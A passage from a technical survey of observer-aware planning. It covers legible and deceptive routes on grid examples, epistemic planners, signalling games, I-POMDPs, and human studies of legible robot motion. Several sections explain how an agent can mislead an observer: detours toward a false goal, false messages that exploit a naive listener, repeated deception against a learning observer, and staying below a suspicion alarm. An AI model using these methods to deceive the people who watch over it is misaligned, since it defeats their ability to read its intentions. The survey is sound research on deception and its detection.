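The left-first route achieves only the first part. An agent that ignores its observer might take the same route, so the observer can't tell whether the agent meant to inform him. An exaggerated movement would look more deliberate, but if the agent overshot column 0, the strict observer would rule out A. He can understand the exaggeration only if his possible worlds include agents that waste steps to communicate.

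Covert deception requires that the observer not suspect anything:

goal(A) ∧ Bel_o goal(B) ∧ Bel_o ¬misleading

The observer must believe that the agent isn't misleading him (Bel_o ¬misleading). If he only lacks the belief that it is (¬Bel_o misleading), he might still think it possible. The two-event construction satisfies the stronger condition automatically, because after the step right the observer believes that the goal is B and that the agent believes this too. In their numerical work, Sreedharan and colleagues similarly assume that the observer doesn't expect the agent to model him, so they don't need to represent further levels of belief.

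Suppose he does think that the step right might come from an agent willing to waste steps. He then keeps A as well as B, and the deception fails completely, even if he considers such agents very rare. The logic has no way to represent a slight suspicion. (The next section deals with observers who reason about the agent's motives.)

The number of levels grows quickly once agents reason about each other. *BeliefNest* (Sagara, Terao and Iwahashi, 2025) represents each level with a separate copy of a Minecraft world. In one test, an ice cream seller tells John and Mary that he will stay at location A. After Mary leaves, he tells John that he is moving to B, then happens to meet Mary and tells her too. John doesn't know about this meeting, so he should expect Mary to look for the seller at A. The paper gives B as both the result and the expected answer, but its explanation implies A, so this may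 be a misprint. The test is weak evidence of whether language models can work out nested beliefs, because the simulator tracked the beliefs and the language model only had to choose an action that fitted them.

### Turning beliefs into ordinary facts

RP-MEP, a planner developed by Muise and colleagues, translates nested beliefs into facts that an ordinary planner can handle. "The observer believes that the agent believes the floor is dry" becomes a single fact that is either true or false. The translation also adds side effects to each action so that the facts stay consistent. For example, if one agent speaks where others can hear it, the planner updates their beliefs and what each of them believes about the others' beliefs.

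One example is Grapevine, a gossip game in which each agent has a secret and can tell everyone in the same room any secret it believes. The planner can look for a plan that spreads every secret to everyone, or one that gives an agent a false belief about what another agent believes.

The user has to limit the depth of nesting, and each additional level can multiply the number of possible facts by twice the number of agents. In another set of problems, a team searches rooms for survivors. Two of these problems, with four agents, took 1.2 and 1.9 seconds to solve when at least one agent had to believe where each survivor was. They took 11.8 and 20.1 seconds when everyone had to believe that everyone else believed it, and the plans grew from 14 and 20 actions to 36 and 42.

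RP-MEP also can't represent a belief of the form "A or B". This doesn't matter on the two-goal grid, because "the goal is not A" can stand for "the goal is B". But with a third goal, C, an observer who rules out C should believe that the goal is A or B, and if he later rules out B, he should conclude that it is A. In RP-MEP, the user would have to write out these conclusions by hand. A planner for obfuscation among many goals therefore needs a richer language, such as the one used by MEPK, the planner presented in *A General Multi-agent Epistemic Planner Based on Higher-order Belief Change* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2018). MEPK accepts arbitrary belief formulas and has a procedure for revising beliefs.

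The richer language can require much more computation. When Muise and colleagues converted their smallest Grapevine problem for MEPK, the description grew from under 100 lines to over 12,000. Their own planner solved the problem in less than a second, while MEPK ran out of memory. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because after the conversion MEPK had to process all the side effects that their translation had added.

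### Explanations as part of the plan

In the wet-floor example, the agent could walk through the water, go around without comment, or go around and mention the water. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) lets a planner make this choice by treating explanations as actions. Mentioning the water would count as m steps and change only what the observer believes about the floor.

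The planner keeps two versions of each fact, one for the agent and one for the observer's belief. It also lists what the observer misunderstands about the agent's actions, and an explanation can correct each misunderstanding. The plan can include an action only if the agent can carry it out and the observer, given the explanations so far, believes the agent can. This makes the plan look possible to the observer but not necessarily best, so the planner also checks whether the observer would consider it the best one.

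In the example, a robot has to cross a damaged building while a commander watches from outside. The commander wrongly believes that one passage is clear, that another is blocked and that a door is locked. An ordinary move has a cost of 10.

- If each explanation costs 1, the robot takes its own best route and explains the state of both passages.
- If each costs 100, it goes through the door. The commander sees the door open and realises that it wasn't locked, so the robot only has to explain one passage.
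- If the commander's doubts about the route only count as a penalty, the robot takes the same route and explains nothing.

The planner can use actions to inform the commander because it predicts what he will learn from them. The white lie on the grid also depends on what the observer learns from the agent's actions. If he could see the agent splash through the water, he would learn that the floor was wet, and the agent couldn't preserve his false belief by taking the route he expected.

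Deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as it is in planning without an observer. The method keeps the complexity at this level by assuming that beliefs are only one level deep, that the robot knows everything the commander believes, and that the commander has a definite belief about every fact. It can therefore represent a mistaken commander but not an undecided one, so it cannot express an obfuscating goal.

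In tests on five standard domains, the new method solved 39 of 75 problems within the time limit, while an earlier method that searched through possible corrections to the observer's model solved 22. Most of the advantage came from one domain, where the new method solved all 15 problems and the earlier one solved 1.

Every explanation must agree with the robot's own model, so the robot can't lie, but it can leave the commander with false beliefs that don't affect how he judges the plan. If a designer removed this requirement, the same planner could choose a false explanation whenever it scored better on the planner's objective than a true one.

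### Recognising plans that target beliefs

An observer can use the same tools to recognise that an agent wants to influence someone's beliefs. In Shvo, Klassen and colleagues (2020), *Epistemic Plan Recognition*, Alice buys a cake for Eve's party and hides it in a bag. If the observer only considers where Alice might want the cake to be, hiding it looks pointless. But it makes sense if her goal is

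at(Cake, Party) ∧ ¬Bel_Eve at(Cake, Party)

To recognise this goal, he has to consider what Alice believes Eve will believe. The same idea would help the observer on the grid. If his candidate goals included "reach A while I believe the goal is B", a step right would fit that goal, and he would still consider at least one world possible when the agent turned left.

Shvo and colleagues also distinguish two ways a plan can fail. It is ill-formed if Alice believes it will work but the observer knows it won't, for instance because she has the wrong address. It is incoherent if it wouldn't achieve the goal even if the beliefs he ascribes to her were true. He can help her if the plan is ill-formed, but if it is incoherent he should question his own assumptions about what she wants or believes.

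Their method uses an epistemic planner to generate plans and applies Ramírez and Geffner's original probabilistic test to goals about beliefs. This gives the observer running the program the degrees of belief that the strict observer lacks, but the agents in that observer's model still either believe something or don't.

Shvo and colleagues tested the method with seven candidate goals per problem. When the observer saw at least 40% of the actions, the true goal was always among the most likely. The exceptions were one setting where MEPK ran out of time and one that they couldn't model for EFP. The table shows the average time in seconds for problems in which the observer saw every action.

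| Planner | Grapevine, depth 1 | Grapevine, depth 3 | Sharing information, depth 1 | Sharing information, depth 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP-MEP | 4.8 | 602 | 79 | 965 |
| MEPK | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 24 |
| EFP | 58 | 58 | 503 | 503 |

MEPK was by far the fastest planner here, but it had failed on the converted Grapevine problem, so how a user describes a problem can matter as much as which planner they choose. The depth of nesting made no difference to EFP. RP-MEP could save time by accepting suboptimal plans, but it then ranked the true goal highest much less often, because the probabilities depend on accurate costs.

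In another experiment, Eve was looking for Alice, who had moved without Eve's knowledge. After seeing 10% of Eve's actions, an observer who knew that Eve was mistaken identified where she was going in 90% of the problems. An observer who assumed that Eve knew Alice's new location did so in only 10% of the problems, and in 15% after seeing 30% of her actions.

### Lies and distrust

An agent can also say where it is going. *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (2015) introduced mA+, a language for describing such situations. It includes actions that change the world, actions that gather information, and announcements, and it lets the user specify who notices each action. The paper left lies and misleading actions for later work. According to Muise and colleagues, the second version of EFP allows untruthful announcements, but only if they don't contradict what the listeners already believe.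 Under that rule, an agent on the grid going to A could claim to be going to B before it moved, but not after the observer had seen it step left.

The effect of a lie also depends on whether the observer trusts the agent. If the agent says "I am going to B", a trusting observer rules out A, while one who ignores what the agent says keeps both worlds. An observer who is convinced that the agent always lies rules out B, so an agent that wants him to believe it is going to B would have to say it is going to A.

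Fabiano proposes to include such attitudes in the language, so that the same announcement can affect listeners differently. He argues that some existing approaches are too rigid, because they update everyone's beliefs automatically but offer only a few fixed types of action. He finds others, such as that of Muise and colleagues, too laborious. They let the user specify the effects of each action freely, but the user can easily forget what one agent should now believe about another. Fabiano wants users to be able to define a new type of action, such as a lie to a suspicious listener, and have the planner work out all the resulting beliefs. By 2021 he had formalised the attitudes but was still developing the general planner that was to use them.

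## Observers who know that the plan is aimed at them

Most of the planners described so far assume a naive observer, who doesn't consider that the agent might be planning to influence what he infers. Miura and Zilberstein call this the keyhole setting, because the observer interprets the agent's movements as if it didn't know anyone was watching. A strategic observer knows or suspects that the agent plans this way, so he has to consider how agents with different goals would try to influence him, as well as how they would pursue those goals.

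### Separate routes and shared routes

Suppose that on the two-goal grid, an agent going to A always steps right and walks up column 5 to suggest B. The naive observer gives B a probability of 0.62 for nine steps. A strategic observer who knows this habit, and knows that agents going to B always start up the middle, infers A from the first step.

Even if agents going to B ignore him and pick one of their 495 shortest routes at random, he learns a lot. A third of those routes begin with a step right, whereas every agent going to A takes that step, so P(A) rises to 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. Only one of the 495 routes runs all the way up column 5. By the time the agent reaches (5,8), P(A) is above 0.99, so its two extra steps have given away its goal.

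Game theorists study such situations as signalling games, in which one player has private information and another responds to the first player's actions. A policy is separating if agents with different information act differently, and pooling if they act alike. Agents going to A and B can pool by walking up column 4. With equal priors, the observer's belief then stays at 0.50 for eight steps. Deeper reasoning doesn't help him during those steps, because the two agents make the same moves and he can't tell them apart even if he knows both policies perfectly. Both agents still need only 12 steps to reach their goals.

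A secure plan, which produces the same signals whichever goal is real, also works this way. If the observer sees only the row, the two agents can look identical until the end.

Suppose an agent going to A bluffs on half its trips by taking column 5 and takes the middle on the rest, while agents going to B always take column 5. A strategic observer gives A a probability of 1/3 when he sees column 5 and 1 when he sees the middle. Over the trips to A, this averages 0.67, which is worse for the agent than the 0.50 it gets from pooling. By Bayes' rule, no policy can push this average below the prior if the observer knows how both kinds of agent behave.

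Bluffing can still help if the agent cares only about the observer's decision. In the earlier barrier example, the observer adds ten steps to the trip to whichever goal he thinks is likelier. If the agent takes column 5 on nine out of ten trips to A, an observer who sees it there gives B a probability of 1/1.9 = 0.53, so he obstructs B. The agent's trips to A then average 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 22 = 14.8 steps, compared with 17 under pooling.

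But the observer also obstructs every agent that really is going to B, and their trips take 22 steps. If one of them went up the middle instead, the observer would mistake it for an agent going to A, and it would arrive in 12 steps. The bluff therefore works only as long as agents going to B don't plan for the observer too.

### When each side models the other

The interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP, introduced by Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi in 2005, is a general model for such problems. In an ordinary POMDP, an agent is uncertain about the state of the world. In an I-POMDP, it is also uncertain about the other agent's model, which covers what the other agent can see, wants and believes, including its beliefs about the first agent. After each step, the first agent works out what the other would have done, seen and concluded under each possible model, and updates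 its probabilities. The nesting has to stop at some level, so the lowest-level agent often follows a simple rule and doesn't model other agents.

Miura and Zilberstein argue that observer-aware planning in its most general form is an I-POMDP. They show that their own observer-aware model follows from it under five assumptions:

1. The observer only watches and takes no actions of his own.
2. The agent knows how he perceives and interprets its behaviour.
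3. He sees every state and every action.
4. The agent sees the full state of the world.
5. The agent's rewards can be written in terms of his belief, as in the observer-aware model.

The agent can then work out exactly what the observer believes at every moment, so it doesn't need probabilities for the observer's possible states of mind. This makes planning much easier. Researchers consider the complexity of a finitely nested I-POMDP to be doubly exponential in the size of the problem, whereas the observer-aware version with a Bayesian observer is PSPACE-complete. But the simplification also prevents the agent from reasoning about what the observer will do in response. The first assumption fails in the barrier example and in any other case where the agent should consider whether being legible would change what the observer does.

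None of the five assumptions requires the observer to be naive, because the function that gives his belief can include reasoning about the agent's motives. But the planner needs this function before it can choose a plan, and a strategic observer's belief depends on which plans he expects the agent to choose.

One way out of this circle is to reason in levels. Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, place an agent unaware of the observer at level 0, an observer who expects such an agent at level 1, and an agent that plans for this observer at level 2. They suggest that an agent at level 4 could plan for an observer at level 3. The table applies this scheme to the two-goal grid, assuming that every agent from level 2 up wants to hide its goal, whether it is A or B.

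| Observer | Expects an agent at | A step left suggests | A step right suggests | To mislead him, an agent going to A steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | Level 0 | A | B | Right |
| Level 3 | Level 2 | B | A | Left |
| Level 5 | Level 4 | A | B | Right |

The best move reverses with each extra round of reasoning by the observer, so an agent that underestimates the observer by one round reveals its goal. The agent can even deceive the level-3 observer without a detour, by taking an ordinary shortest route that starts to the left. A step up leaves all three observers undecided, because they have no reason to connect it with one goal more than the other. An agent that doesn't know how deeply the observer reasons should therefore pool, which here means stepping up whichever goal it has.

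### A buyer and a sceptical seller

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated a buyer and a seller who reason about each other in this way. The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange at opposite ends of a corridor and eats it. The seller sees the choice and the distances but doesn't know how much the buyer likes each fruit. It then sets prices for both, and the buyer has to buy one. The values of the two fruits add up to 10, as do the distances and the prices. Neither agent is rewarded for deceiving or detecting deception. The buyer maximises the value of the fruit it gets, minus the walking and the price it pays, and the seller maximises revenue.

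A buyer who ignores the seller picks the apple if its value is greater than its distance. If the apple is 8 steps away and the buyer picks it, a naive seller infers that it is worth at least 8 and charges just under 8.

A buyer who foresees this will choose a nearby apple whether it likes apples or not. Suppose, ignoring the simulation's small random errors, that the apple is 1 step away and worth 0.5 to the buyer, and the orange is 9 steps away and worth 9.5.

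| First choice | Seller | Gain from the first fruit | Price of the orange | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orange | Naive | 0.5 | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| Apple | Naive | −0.5 | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| Apple | Sceptical | −0.5 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

The sceptical seller knows that every buyer picks the apple when it is this close. The buyers are in effect pooling, so the seller learns nothing from the choice and prices the two fruits equally. The seller has seen through the trick, but this costs the buyer only 0.25 in this example. If the buyer picks the farther fruit, however, the seller takes this as strong evidence that the buyer really likes it.

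Alon and colleagues then added a buyer who plans for the sceptical seller. This buyer behaved much like the previous one, using only minor new tricks when the fruits were about equally far away. Unlike the observers in the grid table, the seller responded to deception by ignoring the buyer's choice rather than reversing its meaning, which left the buyer little to exploit. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) limits its agents to second-order theory of mind for a similar reason, citing earlier findings that deeper levels bring little benefit.

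The results show that deception and scepticism can arise from planning and conflicting interests alone, but they don't show that people reason this way, because the simulation had no human participants. Each buyer met its seller only once, and each agent assumed that the other reasoned exactly one level below itself. A sceptical seller therefore misreads a naive buyer. Alon and colleagues note that in related simulations, agents with misplaced suspicions stopped trusting each other and lost rewards.

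### Showing and doing

If the agent wants to be understood, a strategic observer can learn more than a naive one. Suppose the grid has a third goal, C, at (4,8), midway between A and B. As the section on legible plans explained, no route to C can raise the naive observer's probability for it above one third. But an observer who knows the agent is trying to show its goal would expect an agent going to A to step left and one going to B to step right. If he thinks each would do so nine times out of ten, and otherwise step up, a step up raises P(C) to 1 / (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.83.

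The agent takes the same step in both cases, but the observer learns more when he interprets it as a demonstration, because he then considers what the agent could have done to show a different goal. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) draws this distinction between demonstrating a task to teach it and merely carrying it out.

If the agent isn't trying to show its goal, the same reasoning misleads the observer. Two thirds of the shortest routes to B begin with a step up. An observer who expects a demonstration would then be 83% sure that the goal is C, although the agent was just walking to B. The naive observer would still consider all three goals equally likely. Expecting a demonstration therefore helps only if the observer has good reason to think the agent is giving one.

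### When to believe what the agent says

Miura and Zilberstein also let the agent combine each action with a message or with silence. In their tests, the observer assumes the agent sends a true message with probability 0.4 and a false one with probability 0.1, and otherwise says nothing. On the two-goal grid, the message "I am going to A" would multiply the odds on A by 4, raising P(A) from 0.50 to 0.80. The agent would need to take nearly three steps to the left to have the same effect.

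Words and movements can complement each other. In one maze, each of the five goals has a colour and a shape. The agent's direction makes two goals unlikely, the message "green" counts against a third, and "square" counts against a fourth. The agent saves "green" until its movements have made one of the other green goals unlikely, so that the message leaves fewer possibilities.

The probabilities 0.4 and 0.1 are the same whatever the agent's goal, so this observer treats false messages as random errors. An agent going to A could exploit this by saying "B", which would raise P(B) to 0.80. Saying it twice would raise P(B) to 0.94, because the observer would count the repetition as new evidence. In half of the 60 random mazes in the tests, the planner earned rewards for keeping the observer uncertain. The tests compared search methods and involved no human observers.

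A strategic observer has to consider which agents would make the same claim. If agents going to A and agents going to B both want him to believe they are going to B, both will say "B", so he should ignore the claim. He can believe an agent that has nothing to gain from misleading him.

Movements can be credible even when the agent's and observer's interests conflict, because faking a movement may require a long detour. An agent going to A can walk to (0,0) without lengthening its trip, but an agent going to B would need 20 steps instead of 12. An observer who knows that an agent going to B wouldn't walk eight extra steps to fool him can infer from this route that the agent is going to A. A single step to the left is weaker evidence, since it would add only two steps to the trip of an agent going to B.

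A lie can also fail because the listener can't understand what it is about. In an example from *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, one agent lies about what she believes to another who can't reason about anyone's beliefs. The listener ignores that part of the message, so the lie can't give the listener a false belief about the speaker's beliefs. However, in *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021), agents that were better at reasoning about others resisted propaganda more, though they were only slightly better at telling lies from honest statements.

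### Deceiving the same observer again

A naive observer who sees where the agent ends up can become harder to deceive without thinking about its motives. Suppose his probability of 0.62 for B on column 5 is based on 13 remembered trips, 8 to B and 5 to A. If the agent then takes column 5 to A three times, the count is 8 to 8, and after a fourth such trip he favours A.

The trick lasts longer if other agents use the route honestly. If one agent took column 5 to B for each one that took it to A, B would always remain slightly more probable than A, although its probability would fall toward 0.50. The observer also can't correct his mistake if he never finds out which goal the agent reached. According to Cao and colleagues, *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) examines how perception and memory affect an observer's susceptibility to deception.

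Cao and colleagues tested repeated deception in 400 trips through grids with obstacles and five possible goals. Their observer was a neural network first trained on honest shortest routes. On each trip, it saw the first 40% to 60% of the path and gave each goal a probability. It then received the full path and the true goal, and adjusted. After each trip, the agent received the observer's probabilities and could adjust too.

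The test compared five agents. One was honest, and two used existing methods for keeping the goal ambiguous, including the entropy method of Liu and colleagues. The fourth adjusted its behaviour after each trip to lower the observer's latest probability for the true goal, but the observer had always changed by the time the agent adapted to it. The fifth, called Deceptive Meta Planning, also adjusted the starting point for these updates after every second trip, so that later updates would work better.

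Over 100 repetitions, the entropy method deceived the observer well at first, but its routes hardly changed and the observer learned to recognise them. The new method kept the observer's estimated probability of the true goal lowest throughout. Its paths were somewhat longer, and its routes became more varied over time. In a further test, simulated pirates chased the agent toward the goal that the observer thought most likely. The pirates caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but the new method slowed this increase, and they caught its agent least often.

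In these tests, the agent sees the observer's probabilities after each encounter, an advantage it would rarely have against a real adversary. It is also unclear why the method succeeds. Cao and colleagues prove that the full update includes a term that accounts for how the observer will learn, but their program leaves out second-order terms, apparently including this one, to save computing time. The method may therefore succeed only because its routes are more varied.

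An agent needs to vary its route when the routes to different goals would reveal which goal it has. If agents with different goals pool, meaning they all take the same route, they can use it every day. An observer may learn the route perfectly, but as long as agents with different goals keep using it, he learns only how often each goal occurs.

An observer may also notice that something is wrong without understanding the trick. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) gives agents with shallow reasoning an alarm that compares the other player's behaviour with what they expected. If the two don't match, the agent stops relying on its model of the other player and switches to a defensive policy, such as leaving the game even if that lowers its own reward. This threat makes exploitation less attractive. In two simulated games, one of them zero-sum, the alarm led to fairer outcomes and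 less exploitation.

A deceiver that knows about the alarm can try not to trigger it, though this limits what the deceiver can gain. Looking harmless may be enough. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, a sender that reasons about the receiver imitates one that makes random offers, because the receiver would accept any offer above its own threshold from such a sender. If the alarm is too sensitive, the observer will suspect deception where there is none.

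Cates, Kulkarni and Sreedharan (2023), in *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings*, account for the risk that the target of a plan will become suspicious. In their example, a thief in a showroom thinks that the automatic doors open at random, while a hidden defender chooses which ones open to lead him into a trap. If he waits in a room with three doors and the same one keeps opening, he may begin to doubt that the doors are random, since the chance of a particular door opening five times in a row is only 1 in 243. The defender therefore intervenes for only a limited number of steps, which Cates and colleagues calculate cautiously so that the thief is unlikely to become suspicious. If he hasn't reached a trap by then, the defender tries at least to leave him where he can do little damage.

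## What observer models assume and what errors in them cost

When a planner chooses a route for the belief it will produce in an observer, its success depends on how accurately it predicts that belief. To predict it well, the planner has to get several things right, including whether the observer reasons strategically. In *What’s the Context?*, Masters and Vered examine the many assumptions behind goal recognition, including whether the agent knows it is being watched and whether it wants to help or hinder the observer. The table lists the assumptions that matter most for the plans in the earlier sections.

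| What the planner assumes | Methods that assume it | What an error does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The candidate goals | All methods that compute the observer's belief about goals | A legible plan is less clear than predicted if he has more goals in mind. He won't believe in a false goal he has never considered. |
| The priors | Masters and Sardina assume equal ones | A strong prior can outweigh everything the agent does. |
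| The rationality parameter β | Dragan and Srinivasa, Fisac and colleagues, Savas and colleagues | If the real β is lower, each step tells him less than predicted. If it is higher, detours look odder to him. |
| The cost function and the map | Motion planners assume that he expects short paths on the map they use | An honest detour can point to the wrong goal. |
| What he sees and attends to | Most methods assume he sees everything | He misses signals, or sees steps that the agent thought were hidden. |
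| His memory | The posterior formula assumes he knows where the agent started and has no earlier encounters to learn from | He loses early evidence, or recognises an old trick. |
| His computing power | Almost all the methods that Chakraborti and colleagues reviewed assume a perfectly rational observer | He misses conclusions that a legible plan relies on, or dismisses goals that an obfuscating plan left possible. |

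### A goal the planner left out

Suppose the agent on the two-goal grid takes the left-first route to A, but the observer thinks it might also be going to a coat rack at (0,4) and considers all three goals equally likely. β is 0.25 as before. After four steps left, the agent is 4 steps closer to both A and the coat rack. Each of these goals has a weight of 2.718, and B has a weight of 0.368, so P(A) is 2.718 / 5.804 = 0.47. The planner predicted 0.88. P(A) stays at 0.47 until the agent walks past the coat rack, and it is still only 0.79 when the agent reaches A.

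With Dragan and Srinivasa's falling weights, the legibility score drops from 0.81 to 0.46. But no other shortest route scores above 0.46 with this observer, so the agent chose well and is wrong only about how legible its route is. This error matters if the agent relies on that legibility, for instance by not announcing its goal because it thinks the observer already knows it.

An agent that wants to hide its goal benefits from the same error. If it goes up the middle, P(A) after four steps is 0.33 instead of 0.50. The opposite error is worse for an agent that wants to show a false goal. If B isn't among the observer's candidates, walking toward B can at most make the observer doubt that he understands the agent.

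### An observer who has nearly made up his mind

Now suppose that A and B are the only candidates and the observer is 90% sure of A before the agent moves. The agent takes column 5 to suggest B. The step right multiplies the odds on A by exp(−0.5) = 0.61, lowering them from 9 to 5.46. P(A) is still about 0.85, although the planner predicts 0.38.

A longer detour doesn't solve the problem, because P(A) is still 0.55 even when the agent is standing at B. Since the agent started equally far from both goals, no position can multiply the odds on B by more than exp(β d(A,B)), which is 7.4 here. An observer who starts out more than 88% sure of A will therefore favour A at every point on any route.

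In the earlier example where the observer adds ten steps to the trip to the more likely goal, he would obstruct A. The agent would need 24 steps on the route through column 5, two more than on a shortest route.

Savas and colleagues note that planners usually assume equal priors for a single encounter and can estimate priors from past behaviour when encounters repeat. Equal priors are a reasonable default when the agent knows nothing about the observer, but they may not match what the observer believes. For example, a guard who has seen the day's schedule may be nearly certain of the agent's goal before it enters the hall.

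### What β has to stand for

In the formula, β describes how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that a low value can also mean the observer may be unable to tell apart strategies of similar cost. A low β could therefore describe an observer who expects the agent to be inefficient, or one who expects it to be efficient but has trouble judging which strategies are.

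The efficiency parameter β can also account for errors in the scale of the cost function. Savas and colleagues point out that dividing all costs by a constant has the same effect as changing β. If the observer thinks every step is twice as tiring as the planner assumes, he will react as though β were twice as high.

Such errors can make a deceptive detour too long or too short. In one of Savas and colleagues' examples, an agent whose observer expected high efficiency only had to avoid the cells that an efficient route to its real goal might use. When the observer expected less efficiency, the agent had to go closer to the false goal, up to the point where deception stopped working. Savas and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly how much efficiency the observer expects, and leave the effect of errors to future work.

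### What he knows, where he stands and when he starts watching

In the earlier wet-floor example, an agent going to A had to use column 5 because water covered row 4 to the left of it. Suppose the observer doesn't know about the water or the goal. If the planner assumes the observer has the same map as the agent, it expects a first step to the right to leave the observer undecided, because that step brings the agent closer to both goals by the same amount. On the observer's map the step leads away from A, so P(A) falls to 0.38, and the honest agent unintentionally misleads the observer in the same way as the deceptive one.

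An agent that used the observer's map to predict his belief would still go around the water, but it would move up the middle to (4,3) before stepping right, and it would turn left as soon as it was past the water. The observer would then think B more likely for three steps instead of six.

Chakraborti and colleagues explain why this problem is worse outside motion planning. A motion planner can reasonably assume that people expect short paths. People's expectations about how someone should carry out a task vary much more, so a task planner has no such obvious default.

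The observer's position also matters, because someone watching from the side may hardly notice a robot arm swinging sideways to show which object it is reaching for. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) describes an earlier method by Nikolaidis and colleagues that projects the path and the goals onto a plane aligned with the observer's point of view, then computes the legibility of the projected path.

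A planner that puts most of its evidence at the beginning also assumes that the observer is watching from the start. Suppose he looks up only after the agent has reached (0,0), has no opinion yet, and treats this position as the start. Every step up column 0 brings the agent equally closer to A and B, so the formula keeps his P(A) at 0.50 all the way to A. A staircase path that alternates left and up would serve him better. The agent would be at (2,2) after four steps, and its two remaining leftward steps would raise his P(A) to 0.73.

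### What people in a hallway needed to know

*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) tested two of these assumptions on people who had to act on what they saw. In the first study, 45 people walked back and forth through a narrow hallway, placing stickers at each end, while a slow robot repeatedly came toward them. Each person completed five trials of six crossings, and the robot used a different program in each trial.

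The programs differed in what the robot tried to make clear. The table shows people's ratings of the robot's competence on a nine-point scale, and how long before their closest encounter the person and the robot were on course to pass each other comfortably.

| What the robot made clear | Competence | Seconds before closest encounter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The passing side that was already emerging (Social Momentum) | 5.75 | 1.63 |
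| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 5.66 | 1.16 |
| A side chosen at random | 5.05 | 1.22 |
| Nothing in particular | 5.05 | 0.28 |
| Which end of the hallway it was going to | 4.62 | 0.08 |

Showing the destination was no better than making no attempt to be legible. People also changed speed more abruptly with these two programs than with any of the three that showed a passing side. This is probably because people already knew where the robot was going, since there were only two ends and it was heading for one of them. They needed to know whether it would pass on the left or the right, which the destination program didn't show.

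The adaptive programs in the first two rows also made the robot do more of the avoiding, so people may have rated it higher for getting out of the way. The random-side program gives cleaner evidence for signalling. It often ignored the side people usually took, yet it settled encounters almost a second earlier than the program without legibility, but its competence rating was no higher. Goyal and colleagues chose the timing measure after the study, because people's ratings of how quickly they could tell where the robot was heading showed no significant differences.

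To examine attention, the second study had another 45 people do the same task while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. It tested only the two adaptive programs and the one without legibility, and used the first study's data for undistracted people. The distracted participants' competence and discomfort ratings no longer differed significantly between programs, but the timing still did, at 2.35 seconds for Social Momentum, 1.78 for the other adaptive program and 0.81 without legibility. People also walked more smoothly beside Social Momentum than beside the program without legibility (p < 0.05).

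When Goyal and colleagues tested directly whether distraction changed the effect of any program, they found no evidence that it did on any measure, although the paper's title says that distraction modulates the effects of legible motion. The effect on ratings was significant in only one group, but it may have been the same size in both, so this doesn't show that distraction removed it. The evidence is firmer that some benefits of legible motion survived a moderate distraction.

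Goyal and colleagues represent inattention with a parameter λ that replaces 1/β. In their model, a completely distracted person finds every intention equally likely. They leave experiments with different values of λ to future work, so it isn't clear that a distracted person reasons like an observer with a low β. A clearer signal might reach someone who is looking at his phone, but an observer with a low β would see the signal and discount it, because he expects the robot to wander.

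### People compared with goal-recognition programs

Masters and Sardina expect a person to notice the trick when an agent passes through a false goal without stopping, although their goal-recognition program doesn't. They didn't test this on people. A deceiver can avoid the problem by turning back earlier. Savas and colleagues assume that an agent can't leave a candidate goal after entering it, so their deceptive agent has to turn back before it reaches the false one. If the agent on the grid goes up column 7 instead of through B, P(B) peaks at 0.82 instead of 0.88, and the trip takes 18 steps instead of 20. The observer may still grow suspicious, but doesn't see the agent ignore its supposed destination.

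People can also recognise goals better than a simple efficiency rule would suggest. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* builds on experiments by Berkovitz (2018), in which people often recognised the goal of a far from optimal movement quickly and took longer with optimal movements. The most efficient movement is therefore not always the easiest to read. These results alone don't refute inverse planning, which also predicts that an inefficient movement can be clearer if it leads away from the other goals.

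What people have heard about the agent also matters. In Liu and colleagues' deception study, the participants had been warned about tricks and the program had not, so comparing them doesn't isolate a difference in reasoning.

### Learning the observer model from people

Instead of guessing all these assumptions, a designer can show people some movements and train a program to predict their conclusions. SLOT-V does this with a neural network that gives each position r a value V(r, g) for each goal g. The program adds up the values along the path and converts the totals into probabilities:

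P(g | path) ∝ exp(Σ V(r, g))

Training adjusts the network until the probability it assigns to each goal matches the share of people who guessed that goal. The network takes positions relative to the goal as its only position input and scores each goal separately, so the trained model can be used when goals move or their number changes. Wallkötter and colleagues contrast this with methods that learn how the robot should move, which generally need retraining for a new environment.

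The SLOT-V experiments used a simulated robot arm that reached for cubes on a table. The labels for its movements came from four existing hand-written scoring rules, including Dragan and colleagues' legibility score, rather than from people. SLOT-V learned to predict these rules closely, worked with unfamiliar arrangements and numbers of cubes, and needed less data than a competing method that learns from ranked examples. These results show that SLOT-V can represent several existing observer models, but do not show whether it can represent human observers.

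Because the sum ignores the order of the positions, a path and its reverse always get the same probabilities. SLOT-V therefore can't learn that approaching a goal means something different from walking away from it.

More data won't necessarily help if observers disagree. Chakraborti and colleagues question how useful a model learned from a crowd is for one person. Suppose half the people in the hall start out 90% sure of A and the other half 90% sure of B. A model of the average observer has a prior of 0.50 and predicts that column 5 will make B the likelier goal. But P(B) rises to 0.15 in the first group and 0.94 in the second, so the agent walks two extra steps without changing which goal anyone thinks is likelier.

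### Expectations and preferences

Labels can also measure the wrong thing. Wallkötter and colleagues describe the observer model as the user's preferences about how the robot should move, but the human labels they propose are guesses about the robot's goal. The two can differ, since the man in the hall may expect the woman to squeeze past his table but prefer that she didn't.

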